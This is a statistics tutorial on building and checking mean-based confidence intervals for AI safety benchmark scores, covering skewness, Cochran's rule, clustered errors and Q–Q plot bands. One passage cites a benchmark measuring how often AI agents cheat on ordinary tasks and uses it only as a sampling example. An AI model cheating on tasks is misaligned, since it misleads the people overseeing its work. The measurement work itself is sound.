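Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use a scale with practically no upper limit. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' ratings into one harm value h between 0 and 1 for each of the four dimensions, and then calculated the prompt's score as

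L = −Σ ln(1 − hᵢ)

with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm to keep it finite. A harm value of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, 0.9 adds 2.30 and 0.99 adds 4.61. The logarithm keeps the prompts in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, so a Q–Q plot of L has a much steeper right-hand end than a plot of the same harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main measure is CVaR95 (conditional value at risk), the average score over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of the 901. On a Q–Q plot, CVaR95 is the average height of the points to the right of 1.64 on the horizontal axis.

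| Model | Mean score | CVaR95 | 95% interval for CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30 to 4.25 |

The worst 5% of prompts contribute about 42% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean score. The published interval for that mean implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.98. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a CVaR95 of about 2.5, well below the observed 3.78. About a third of its values would also be negative, which the scores cannot be. The scores are therefore strongly right-skewed, and Abhishek and colleagues describe them as "heavy-tailed, right-skewed".

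Claude has the lower mean but the higher CVaR95. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference, because the gap in CVaR95 is 0.28 and each interval is more than twice as wide as that. The paper's abstract also mentions more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages. Its results don't support this, since CVaR95 differs by at most 13% among models whose means are within 10% of each other. The clearer lesson for a mean-based interval is that a small share of prompts can account for a large part of the average.

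### Which numbers to plot

In every example so far, each point stands for one prompt. This is correct only if the model answered each prompt once, the prompts are unrelated, and the average describes a single model. More generally, the plot should show the numbers whose standard deviation is used to calculate the standard error, and those numbers should be independent.

#### Several runs of each prompt

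A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers often run each prompt several times. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. The Q–Q plot should also use these averages.

Suppose there are n prompts with K runs each. Let V be the variance of the prompts' true failure rates, and W the average variance between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the overall average is

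(V + W/K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the researcher adds prompts.

If each of 25 scenarios is run 100 times and the true failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, as in Miller's example. The correct standard error is √[(1/12 + 1/600)/25], or 0.058. If the analyst treats the 2,500 runs as independent, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5/√2,500, or 0.01. With an average of 0.50, the correct 95% interval is about 0.38 to 0.62, and the incorrect one is 0.48 to 0.52.

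The incorrect interval is too narrow because running each scenario 100 times measures its failure rate precisely but gives no information about a 26th scenario. If every scenario either always failed or never failed, the last 99 runs of each would just repeat the first. The experiment therefore gives 25 independent points, not 2,500.

Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for its size, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. The pooled variance is too small by a factor of 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. Here ρ is V/(V + W), or 1/3, so the factor is 34. The ratio of the two standard errors is the square root of that factor, or 5.8.

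The 2,500 separate runs appear on their plot as two flat lines of points, at 0 and 1, while the 25 averages can fall anywhere between. If the failure rates are spread evenly, the plot of the averages has the S shape that short tails produce.

A few runs of each prompt give most of the possible reduction in the variance of the average. In Miller's example, two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

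Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a benchmark of this kind. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The headline figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios, so a Q–Q plot for one model should have 25 points, one for each scenario's cheating rate.

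For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 0.8%, those 25 rates add up to only 20 percentage points. That total could come from a single scenario with a rate of 20%, in which case the plot would show 24 points at zero and one above them. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, which would leave fewer than 25 independent points.

#### Two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the analyst should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and plot the differences. Suppose model A fails on 17 of 100 prompts, model B fails on 11, and both fail on 8 of them. A's score minus B's is then 1 on the 9 prompts where only A fails, −1 on the 3 where only B fails, and 0 on the other 88, so the plot has three flat runs with a long one in the middle.

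The average difference is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.034. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.049. Pairing helps because the models tend to fail on the same prompts, and subtraction removes that shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's text puts the reduction at a third in this case, but his formula gives a half.)

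Separate plots for the two models can't show the shape of the differences between their scores, because sorting each model's scores loses track of which ones came from the same prompt. Two sets of harm scores may both have long right tails, but subtracting one set from the other flips its tail to the left. If the models are about equally harmful, the differences are roughly symmetric, with unusually large values on both sides. Prompts that both models refuse give a difference of zero, so the flat run of tied points moves from the low end of the plot to the middle.

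*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to more than two language models with repeated-measures analysis of variance and mixed-effects models. A mixed-effects model splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the language model, an effect of the group of prompts and leftover noise. It assumes that the group effects and the noise are normally distributed, so the analyst should plot estimates of those two parts instead of the raw scores.

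#### Families of related prompts

Safety prompts often come in families, such as variations on one template or translations of one request. If a model's answers within a family tend to be similar, each point on the plot should be a family's average score. The 20 HarmfulQA prompts about misusing cultural studies would then appear as one point.

Miller's adjusted standard error, called a clustered standard error, leads to the same choice. If there are G families of equal size, his formula for comparing two models on clustered questions, applied to one model's scores, simplifies to

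SE² = Σ (x̄_c − x̄)² / G²

where x̄_c is the average of family c and x̄ is the overall average. The individual scores have dropped out and only the family averages remain. The result is almost the same as the ordinary standard error of G family averages, which has G(G − 1) in place of G². If the families differ in size, the analyst should plot each family's total deviation from the overall average, since larger families then have more influence on the result.

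The adjustment can be large. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems translated into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large, so a shared passage doesn't always make answers similar.

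Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few families. *GYROval* cites the econometricians Cameron and Miller (not the Miller of the error-bars paper) as saying that about 50 families are usually needed. It gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 families. A safety set with hundreds of prompts built from a dozen templates is in that range, and a correct Q–Q plot of its scores has only a dozen points.

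## How much non-normality can a mean-based interval bear?

A mean-based interval works under most departures from normality, but it handles skewness badly. The effect depends mainly on γ/√n, the skewness of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which is also the skewness of the average. The interval still works when this ratio is small, even if the scores are as far from a bell curve as 75 zeros and 75 ones. With a large ratio, it misses the true average too often, and nearly always on the same side.

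Student expected serious errors only from a very extreme departure from normality, but Politis (2016) warns that the t statistic's distribution can differ greatly from the textbook one "even under moderate non-normality".

### How skewness shifts the errors to one side

The interval contains the true average μ whenever the t statistic, T = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n), lies between −t and t. If the scores are normal, T follows Student's t distribution. In 1988 Peter Hall published an approximation for other distributions, which Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, reproduces. With only its largest correction, it is

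P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n)

The left side is the probability that T is at most x. Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x, φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and γ is the skewness of the population of scores. For a symmetric population, γ is zero and only Φ(x) remains.

The whole interval lies below μ when T is less than −t. At x = −1.96, Φ(x) is 0.025, φ(x) is 0.058 and 2x² + 1 is 8.68, so the correction is about 0.085 × γ/√n. For a population with a skewness of 2 and a sample of 30 prompts, γ/√n is 0.365 and the correction is 0.031. The chance that the whole interval lies below the true average therefore rises from 2.5% to about 5.6%. A skewness of 2 is not unusual for harm scores, and the ten invented scores used to define the interval had a skewness of 1.8.

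For intervals wholly above μ, subtracting the same 3.1 percentage points gives −0.6%. A probability can't be negative, so the approximation is already inaccurate at this ratio. Hall's expansion has a further term, proportional to 1/n, that corrects most of the error. With that term, the expansion predicts that about 7.1% of intervals will lie wholly below μ and 0.9% wholly above it for an exponential population, which has a skewness of exactly 2.

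Most of this lopsidedness comes from the sample standard deviation s. If the analyst could use the population's standard deviation instead, the correction would be −γ(x² − 1)φ(x)/(6√n), which at x = −1.96 is a third as large and has the opposite sign. With s in the formula, a sample with few severe responses gives an interval that is both too low and too narrow, as in the study of medical costs by Lumley and colleagues. A sample with too many severe responses has a high average, but its s is also large, so the interval is usually wide enough to reach down to μ.

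When harm scores are right-skewed, the interval's errors more often understate harm than overstate it. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% on a pass/fail evaluation of 100 prompts. By exact calculation, the 95% t interval lies wholly below 10% in 5.8% of evaluations (those with five failures or fewer) and wholly above it in 1.0% (those with 18 or more). A developer who treats the upper end of the interval as the highest plausible failure rate is therefore wrong at more than twice the intended rate of 2.5%.

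The direction reverses for scores near the ceiling, where γ is negative, so the interval for a model that complies with nearly every harmful request tends to overstate harm.

### Both sides together

Coverage counts the misses on both sides, so the largest correction cancels out of it: skewness adds as many misses below μ as it removes above. What remains is the smaller term. For a nominal 95% interval with Student's multiplier, Owen gives

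coverage ≈ 0.95 + (0.117/n) × (0.14κ − 2.12γ²)

where 0.117 is twice the height of the normal curve at 1.96. The new symbol κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive for heavy tails.

Skewness affects coverage much more than tail weight does, as the two coefficients show. With 30 prompts, coverage is about 92% for an exponential population (γ = 2, κ = 6) and about 95.3%, slightly above the target, for a symmetric population with the same κ. Occasional extreme values on both sides shift the average but also widen the interval, and the widening has the larger effect on coverage.

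The formula also shows that the shortfall in coverage is proportional to 1/n, while the imbalance between the two sides is proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter but only halves the imbalance. As a result, an interval can have nearly the right coverage while almost all of its errors still fall on one side.

Using 1.96 in place of Student's t, and n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, adds a further −3.35 to the bracket in the formula, which lowers coverage by about 1.3 percentage points at n = 30. Switching to t removes this loss but leaves the skewness term unchanged. Chaffin, in *An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test*, also favours t in most cases. The exceptions are small samples from populations with extremely high kurtosis, or with a long tail on the same side as the one-sided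 test's rejection region. For right-skewed harm scores, the dangerous errors are on the side opposite the long tail, so there is no reason to prefer 1.96.

### Cochran's rule

The survey statistician William Cochran turned the link between skewness and sample size into a simple rule: use the ordinary interval only if

n > 25γ²

He meant it for populations whose main departure from normality is marked positive skewness. *How Large Must the Sample Size Be?* (Dalén, 1983) quotes him as aiming for a 95% interval to be wrong "not more than 6 % of the time". Owen's formula gives nearly the same answer, with the skewness term lowering coverage by one percentage point, to 94%, at n = 25γ². The errors are still lopsided at that size, with about 4.7% of intervals wholly below μ and 1.3% wholly above it.

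For a skewness of 2, the rule requires more than 100 prompts. For pass/fail scores with failure rate p, the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√[p(1 − p)], so a 2% failure rate has a skewness of 6.9 and requires about 1,180 prompts. The rule can also be solved for the largest skewness, and the lowest failure rate, that a test set of a given size can handle. The table shows these limits for the sizes of some common safety sets.

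| Prompts | Largest skewness | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 100 (JBB-Behaviors) | 2.0 | 15% |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 3.5 | 6.5% |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 4.0 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 2.3% |

The same limits apply to high failure rates, so a set of 100 prompts suits failure rates between 15% and 85%. A model that fails on 8 of 100 prompts is outside that range, and testing it would take about 240 prompts. At the lowest failure rate the rule allows, the expected number of failures is about 15 for 100 prompts and 23 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 25. It is therefore easier to remember that a result with at least 25 failures and 25 passes satisfies the rule, whatever the size of the set.

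Later statisticians have tested and adjusted the rule. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived it from an expansion of the same type as Hall's. They started with an average whose standard deviation is known, then extended the rule to intervals that use s.

Dalén, who worked at Statistics Sweden, tested Cochran's rule on populations of zeros and ones. Cochran had separate criteria for those populations, but they are useful test cases because they can have any degree of skewness and a computer can calculate the t interval's coverage exactly. Dalén found that coverage doesn't rise smoothly with sample size. In a population of 300 with 30 ones, coverage is 95.6% for samples of 29 but 82.6% for samples of 30. The drop comes from one common outcome, a sample with exactly one 1. With 29 observations, the interval for that outcome ends at 0.1016 and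 includes the true value of 0.10. With 30, it ends at 0.0980 and misses it. Adding one prompt to a test set can therefore make the interval less reliable.

Because of these jumps, a constant of 25 doesn't guarantee 94% coverage for pass/fail scores at every sample size above the limit. Dalén therefore also averaged coverage over neighbouring sample sizes, and found that a constant of about 20 was enough for 94%, 11 for 93% and 5 for 90%. He used a slightly different measure of skewness, based on the absolute sizes of the deviations, which almost equals γ for very skewed populations but doesn't fall to zero for symmetric ones. This fixes a flaw in Cochran's rule, under which any number of prompts would be enough at a failure rate of 50%. With a constant of 20, Dalén's version requires 20 prompts at that rate and nearly 2,000 at a failure rate of 1%.

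The constants also worked for continuous populations. Dalén built 24 such populations from four families of skewed distributions and simulated five sample sizes for each. Coverage fell below the expected level in only five of the 120 combinations, and never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, restated the rule as a requirement that the estimate's skewness be below 0.2. For a simple random sample, this is equivalent to Cochran's rule, because γ/√n < 0.2 is the same condition as n > 25γ². The restated rule also works for samples that aren't simple random samples. If a safety set consists of families of related prompts, the relevant skewness is that of the average over families, which can stay large even with many prompts if they come from only a dozen templates.

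All these rules require the population's skewness, which an analyst has to estimate from the sample. Dalén warns that the sample skewness is a biased estimate, and that the bias can be considerable in the cases where someone would want to use the rule. For proportions, Kott and Levine found in limited simulations that the estimated skewness tended to be slightly too high, which makes the check a little stricter than necessary. This result doesn't extend to continuous harm scores, where a sample can easily miss the long tail.

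### Simulated evaluations

Cochran and Dalén were thinking of surveys. Two recent studies simulate AI evaluations instead.

To simulate pass/fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This gave 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated the experiment five times. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval with a multiplier of 1.96 contained it only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

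That figure is an average over all success rates, and rates near 0 and 1 cause most of the shortfall. For 100 prompts, the exact coverage is 94% when the true failure rate is 50%, but only 87% when it is 2%. Good safety results are usually close to the 2% case.

Bowyer and colleagues also give a warning sign that needs no simulation. The lower end of the interval falls below zero whenever the observed failure rate is less than 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With either n = 20 or n = 100 prompts, this happens when the model fails on three or fewer. The impossible lower limit comes from the same skewness that makes the upper limit too low, so cutting the interval off at zero hides the warning sign and leaves the upper limit wrong.

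Student's multiplier only partly solves the problem. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the exact theory requires s to be independent of the average, but for pass/fail scores the average determines s completely. When they used t intervals to compare two models, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 1 wide, which is too wide to be useful. In simulations with groups of related questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors also had coverage that was too low when there was little data.

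*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers more types of score. The simulated populations include pass/fail scores with 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. One of the continuous distributions is zero-inflated, with 70% of scores exactly zero. For each distribution and sample size, Arawjo drew 2,000 samples and calculated the coverage of many types of 95% interval.

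A second set of tests used real evaluation results. Arawjo took the scores of language models on large benchmarks, treated the average over the full benchmark as the true value, and drew small random subsets. Most of the benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning, but two, Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench, measure safety. There were no suitable large benchmarks with ratings. The table gives the coverage of the t interval.

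| Type of score | Simulated, n = 15 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Real data, n = 15 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 72.2% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | – | – | – |

With 15 prompts, the interval for pass/fail scores misses the true average more than a quarter of the time, while the interval for ratings has almost exactly its nominal coverage. Using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier makes little difference, with coverage for pass/fail scores at 69.1%.

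The 72% coverage for pass/fail scores is an average of very different results, so it does not apply to every 15-prompt test. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates are 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, and they pull the average down. An exact calculation for 15 prompts gives coverage of 26% when the rarer outcome has a probability of 2%, 54% at 5% and 79% at 10%. For pass rates from 20% to 80%, coverage is between 95% and 97%. The interval is nearly useless for a model that fails on one prompt in 50, mostly because 15 prompts will usually include no failures.

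Coverage is better on real data partly because few real benchmarks have average scores as close to 0 or 1 as the most extreme simulated populations. Coverage above 95% at n = 100 probably also reflects drawing subsets from a fixed benchmark. When a subset is a sizeable part of the full set, its average varies less than the ordinary formula assumes, so the interval is too wide. The real-data figures are encouraging for ability tests with middling scores, but they are weaker evidence about a well-defended model's harm scores, which tend to cluster near one end of the scale.

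Arawjo also reports coverage for the worst single combination of distribution and sample size, which is 38% for continuous scores and 93% for ratings. Skewness alone is unlikely to lower coverage to 38%. Several bootstrap intervals have almost the same worst coverage, which suggests that in many of those samples the scores were all identical, giving intervals with no width.

### Which plots should worry an analyst

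Rounding scores to ratings from 1 to 5 hardly affects the interval, because it does little to their skewness. This is true even though the ratings form a staircase on a normal Q–Q plot that looks far from normal, and with a few hundred prompts any formal test would reject normality. Even the most skewed of Arawjo's rating distributions has a skewness of only about 0.8, for which Cochran's rule requires just 15 prompts.

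Ratings can still be highly skewed, though. If 95% of a model's responses get a 1 and 5% get a 5, the skewness is 4.1, the same as for pass/fail scores with a 5% failure rate. Arawjo didn't simulate a distribution like that. The reassuring result applies to staircases with fairly balanced steps, and an analyst who sees one very long step at the bottom and a short one at the top should treat it as a long right tail.

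Ranking two plots by r, the correlation between the scores and the normal quantiles, can put the one with the less accurate t interval first. In large samples, r is about 0.90 for exponential scores and 0.80 for pass/fail scores with a 50% failure rate. But with 15 prompts, the t interval covers the true mean 96% of the time for the pass/fail scores and, by Owen's formula, about 89% of the time for the exponential ones. Coverage is lower for the exponential scores because they are asymmetric, so their plot, unlike the pass/fail plot, looks different when rotated 180 degrees.

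An analyst reading the plot should compare its two ends. Flat runs in the middle, gaps between groups, and tails that are heavy or short on both sides do little harm if the left half mirrors the right. A curve that bends one way throughout is a reason to calculate the skewness and divide it by √n. If the result is above 0.2, the upper end of the interval is probably too low.

Comparing two models on the same prompts often reduces the problem, because subtracting their scores cancels part of the skew. In the earlier example, model A failed on 17 of 100 prompts and model B on 11. Their scores have skewnesses of about 1.8 and 2.5, for which Cochran's rule requires 77 and 155 prompts. The differences have a skewness of about 1.0 and require 24. By this rule, 100 prompts are too few for a reliable interval around model B's failure rate but enough for one around the difference between the models.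 The benefit disappears if only one model fails, since the differences are then as skewed as that model's scores.

### Do large samples make the check needless?

Lumley and colleagues argued that researchers with large public health data sets needn't worry about normality, and their data on medical costs are the best evidence for this. The costs had a skewness of 8.8, far higher than that of most harm scores, yet intervals from samples of 649 people had a coverage of 94.9%. Cochran's rule would have required more than 1,900 people, so it was much too cautious about coverage here.

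Hesterberg (2008), in *It's Time To Retire the "n >= 30" rule*, says that a t interval needs more than 5,000 observations for an exponential population, which has a skewness of only 2. Hall's largest correction gives a similar number, about 4,600. Cochran's rule requires 100. Hesterberg's standard is stricter because he wants the interval to miss between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side, while Cochran's rule lets too many misses on one side make up for too few on the other.

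The same correction suggests that the misses behind the medical study's 94.9% coverage were also lopsided, with about 5.4% of intervals wholly below the true mean and practically none above it. The overall coverage is right, but almost every interval that missed would have underestimated the cost.

The right standard depends on what the interval is for. Coverage is adequate for a general idea of the uncertainty, and Lumley and colleagues are then right that samples of many hundreds are large enough, unless failures are very rare. A safety claim usually depends on one end of the interval, because the developer wants to say that the failure rate is no higher than some figure. Hesterberg's standard is closer to what is needed for that purpose, but no common safety set comes near 5,000 prompts.

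No single sample-size threshold works for every evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues put "a few hundred" in their title but deliberately avoid naming an exact threshold, because whether a sample is large enough depends heavily on context. Skewness accounts for much of that dependence, which is why 40 prompts are plenty for a model that fails on half of them but 1,000 are too few for one that fails on 1%.

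A formal test of normality doesn't help with this decision. With 500 prompts, it would reject normality as firmly for balanced ratings, which don't harm the interval, as for zero-inflated scores, which may harm it a lot. With 15 prompts, it may not reject normality for either.

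## How much can the plot show with ten, thirty or a hundred prompts?

With ten prompts, a normal Q–Q plot shows only gross departures from normality, and clearly skewed scores usually look normal. With a hundred, it shows nearly any smooth skewness large enough to make a mean-based interval inaccurate. Thirty prompts fall in between. The Shapiro–Wilk test measures how straight the plot is, and for one moderately skewed distribution it detects the skew in about a quarter of samples of 10, three quarters of samples of 30 and practically all samples of 100.

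### Why normal samples look crooked

Ten scores drawn from an exactly normal distribution rarely form a straight line on the plot. The points' horizontal positions are fixed, so the crookedness comes from their heights. These heights are the order statistics, which vary from sample to sample, and they vary most at the two ends because scores are sparse in the tails.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how much the largest of n normal values varies. In units of the population's standard deviation, its own standard deviation is about

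0.5675 − 0.4205 × arctan[0.5556 × (ln ln n − 0.9148)]

The table gives the result for three sample sizes and the range that contains the largest value in 95% of samples. The last column shows the average largest value if the scores came from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. All values except the number of prompts are in standard deviations, and positions are measured from the population mean.

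| Prompts | Average largest value, normal | Its standard deviation | 95% range | Average largest value, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 to 2.80 | 1.93 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.50 | 1.20 to 3.14 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 1.80 to 3.48 | 4.19 |

If harm scores are normal with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of ten scores can easily fall anywhere from 0.35 to 0.58. If the scores were exponential instead, the highest would be only 0.39 standard deviations higher on average, which is less than its ordinary variation of 0.59. A high last point is therefore weak evidence of a long tail when there are ten prompts. The average increase is about twice the ordinary variation with 30 prompts and nearly four times with 100.

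The low end of the plot is slightly more informative in a small sample. An exponential score can't lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the lowest of ten averages −0.90, compared with −1.54 for normal scores. That gap of 0.64 is a little larger than the ordinary variation. An analyst with ten harm scores should look for a missing lower tail as well as a long upper one.

Chance also tends to produce smooth bends instead of scatter, because neighbouring sorted scores are correlated. In normal samples of ten, the two highest values have a correlation of about 0.63. If the highest score is unusually high, the one below it probably is too, and the two points together look like the start of a heavy tail. This is one reason normal data often give plots as curved as the plot of 70 IQ scores that Ryan and Joiner thought might worry a beginner.

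Adding prompts reduces random variation much faster in the middle of the plot than at the ends. The standard deviation of a middle point falls from 0.39 with ten prompts to 0.13 with 100, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the highest point falls only from 0.59 to 0.43, and with 1,000 prompts it is still 0.35.

### A limit on visible skewness

The number of prompts also limits how skewed a sample can look. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews a bound that J. E. Wilkins proved in 1944. Whatever the scores are, the size of the sample skewness can't exceed

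(n − 2)/√(n − 1)

This is 2.67 for ten scores, 5.20 for 30 and 9.85 for 100. (The bound applies when the standard deviation has n in its denominator. With n − 1, as in the examples so far, the skewness and its limit are both slightly smaller.)

A sample's skewness reaches its limit when all the scores except one are equal. On a pass/fail evaluation, that means one failure in n prompts, and the limit equals the skewness of a population with a failure rate of 1/n. Scores from ten prompts therefore can't be more skewed than a population in which 10% of responses fail. Scores from a model that fails 2% of the time have a skewness of about 6.9, and a sample can be that skewed only if it has at least 50 prompts.

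Most small samples from such a model contain no failures, so they give no sign of skewness. The chance of drawing a sample without failures is 82% with ten prompts, 55% with 30 and 13% with 100. For these samples, the plot is a level line at zero and the skewness is undefined because the standard deviation is zero.

Continuous scores have a similar problem. Cox simulated 10,000 samples of 50 from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) with a skewness of 6.2, but the average sample skewness was only 2.6. Cochran's rule, n > 25γ², where γ is the skewness, requires more than 950 prompts for the true value but only about 170 for the sample average. An analyst who applies the rule to the sample skewness can therefore greatly underestimate the number of prompts needed. In a deliberately extreme version with a true skewness of about 8 × 10³¹, the average sample skewness was 6.1,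 close to 6.86, the maximum possible for a sample of 50.

### Bands around the line

Some programs draw a band around the reference line to help the reader tell chance variation from a real departure from normality. There are three common ways to draw the band, and they differ most at the ends of the plot.

A pointwise band marks, separately for each rank, the range that contains 95% of the values at that rank in normal samples. The table above gives this range for the highest point. Each point on the plot has its own chance of falling outside the band. With 100 scores, the highest and lowest points are almost independent, so at least one of them falls outside in nearly 10% of normal samples, before counting the other 98. Weine and colleagues conclude that a pointwise band does little to make the plot easier to interpret.

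A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain every point at once in 95% of normal samples. The oldest kind comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of the sample below each value with the share of the normal distribution below it. With 100 scores, the band allows these shares to differ by up to about 0.134 anywhere on the plot. The highest scores are often the reason for running a safety evaluation, but the band places no upper limit on the top 13, because adding 0.134 to the share of the sample below them gives more than 1. With ten scores, it places no upper limit on the top four.

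The equal-local-level band instead gives the score at every rank the same chance, η, of falling outside its limits. If the scores come from a normal population, the share of that population below the i-th smallest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. The limits at rank i are the η/2 and 1 − η/2 quantiles of that distribution, converted to normal quantiles with Φ⁻¹.

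The remaining step is to find the η that keeps the chance of any point leaving the band at 5%. Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues (2013) find it by simulation in *The Power to See*. They draw 5,000 samples and calculate a two-sided p-value for each point, which measures how unusual the point is for its rank. They keep the smallest p-value from each sample, and η is the value that 5% of these minimums fall below. The R package qqconf, by Weine and colleagues, looks η up in precomputed tables, so the band appears almost instantly.

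Aldor-Noiman and colleagues compared the equal-local-level and Kolmogorov–Smirnov bands on simulated samples of 100, using each population's true mean and standard deviation. The table shows how often each band detected the departure from normality.

| Population | Equal-local-level band | Kolmogorov–Smirnov band |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, 5 degrees of freedom (skewness 1.3) | 95% | 35% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 50% | 14% |
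| Laplace (heavy tails) | 49% | 24% |
| Uniform (short tails) | 81% | 61% |

The equal-local-level band has only small disadvantages compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band. It is almost as narrow in the middle of the plot, and it did slightly worse on only one of the 13 populations, a Poisson distribution. The bands also differ on real data. For IBM's monthly stock returns from 1967 to 2008, five points in the lower tail fall outside the equal-local-level band, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band contains them all.

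### When the line is fitted to the scores

These comparisons assume that the analyst knows the population's mean and standard deviation. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both from the same scores that are plotted, which can make a band almost useless.

Weine and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 10,000 normal samples at each of three sizes and counting how often a nominal 5% equal-local-level band rejected them. They estimated the centre and spread in several ways. Their measures of spread included the MAD, which is the median distance of the scores from their median, and Sₙ and Qₙ, which are based on distances between pairs of scores. An extreme score has little influence on any of the three.

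| Centre and spread | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.11% | 0.35% | 1.11% |
| Median and MAD | 9.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Median and Qₙ | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Median and Sₙ | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| True values | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the band rejected 11 of the 10,000 normal samples of 100, when it should have rejected about 500. Both are calculated from the sample being checked, so the line is higher when the scores happen to be high, and steeper when the lowest and highest scores are unusually far apart. Fitting the line this way removes much of the variation that the band allows for, so the points lie well inside it.

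The band's low false-alarm rate also makes it less likely to detect real departures from normality. Although it is labelled 5%, it behaves like a test at the 0.1% level, so a reader who sees every point inside it will be more reassured than the plot justifies.

With ten prompts, a plot can stay inside its simultaneous band even when a correlation test rejects normality. This happens with the ten harm scores plotted earlier, which range from 0.02 to 0.90. Their correlation with the normal quantiles is 0.79, low enough to reject normality at the 1% level. Their mean is 0.188 and their standard deviation 0.268, so the score of 0.90 lies 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, which is within the upper pointwise limit of 2.80 for the highest of ten. The other nine points are also within their pointwise limits, so a simultaneous band, which is wider, contains the whole plot.

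No score, however high, could have crossed the simultaneous band at that last point. In a sample of n, the highest score can't be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations above the mean, because raising it also raises the mean and the standard deviation. For ten scores the maximum is 2.85, which is below the band's upper limit. Even if nine responses score 0 and the tenth scores 1, the tenth stays inside the band.

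By contrast, the quartile line's estimates of centre and spread put the score of 0.90 about 9.3 standard deviations from the centre, far beyond any band. But quartiles vary a lot in samples of ten, so a standard band around this line would reject too many normal samples, as the band based on the MAD does. The default in qqconf, the median with Sₙ, comes closest to the intended 5% rejection rate in the simulations, although the smallest samples there had 100 scores.

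Another solution is to rebuild the band to allow for the fitting. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues standardise each simulated normal sample with its own estimated mean and standard deviation before calculating the limits. This band is narrower and should reject 5% of normal samples again. The next table compares it with two formal tests on samples of 100. The Lilliefors test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test corrected for estimated parameters.

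| Population | Rebuilt band | Shapiro–Wilk | Lilliefors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, 5 degrees of freedom (skewness 1.3) | 99% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Chi-square, 100 degrees of freedom (skewness 0.3) | 14% | 15% | 11% |
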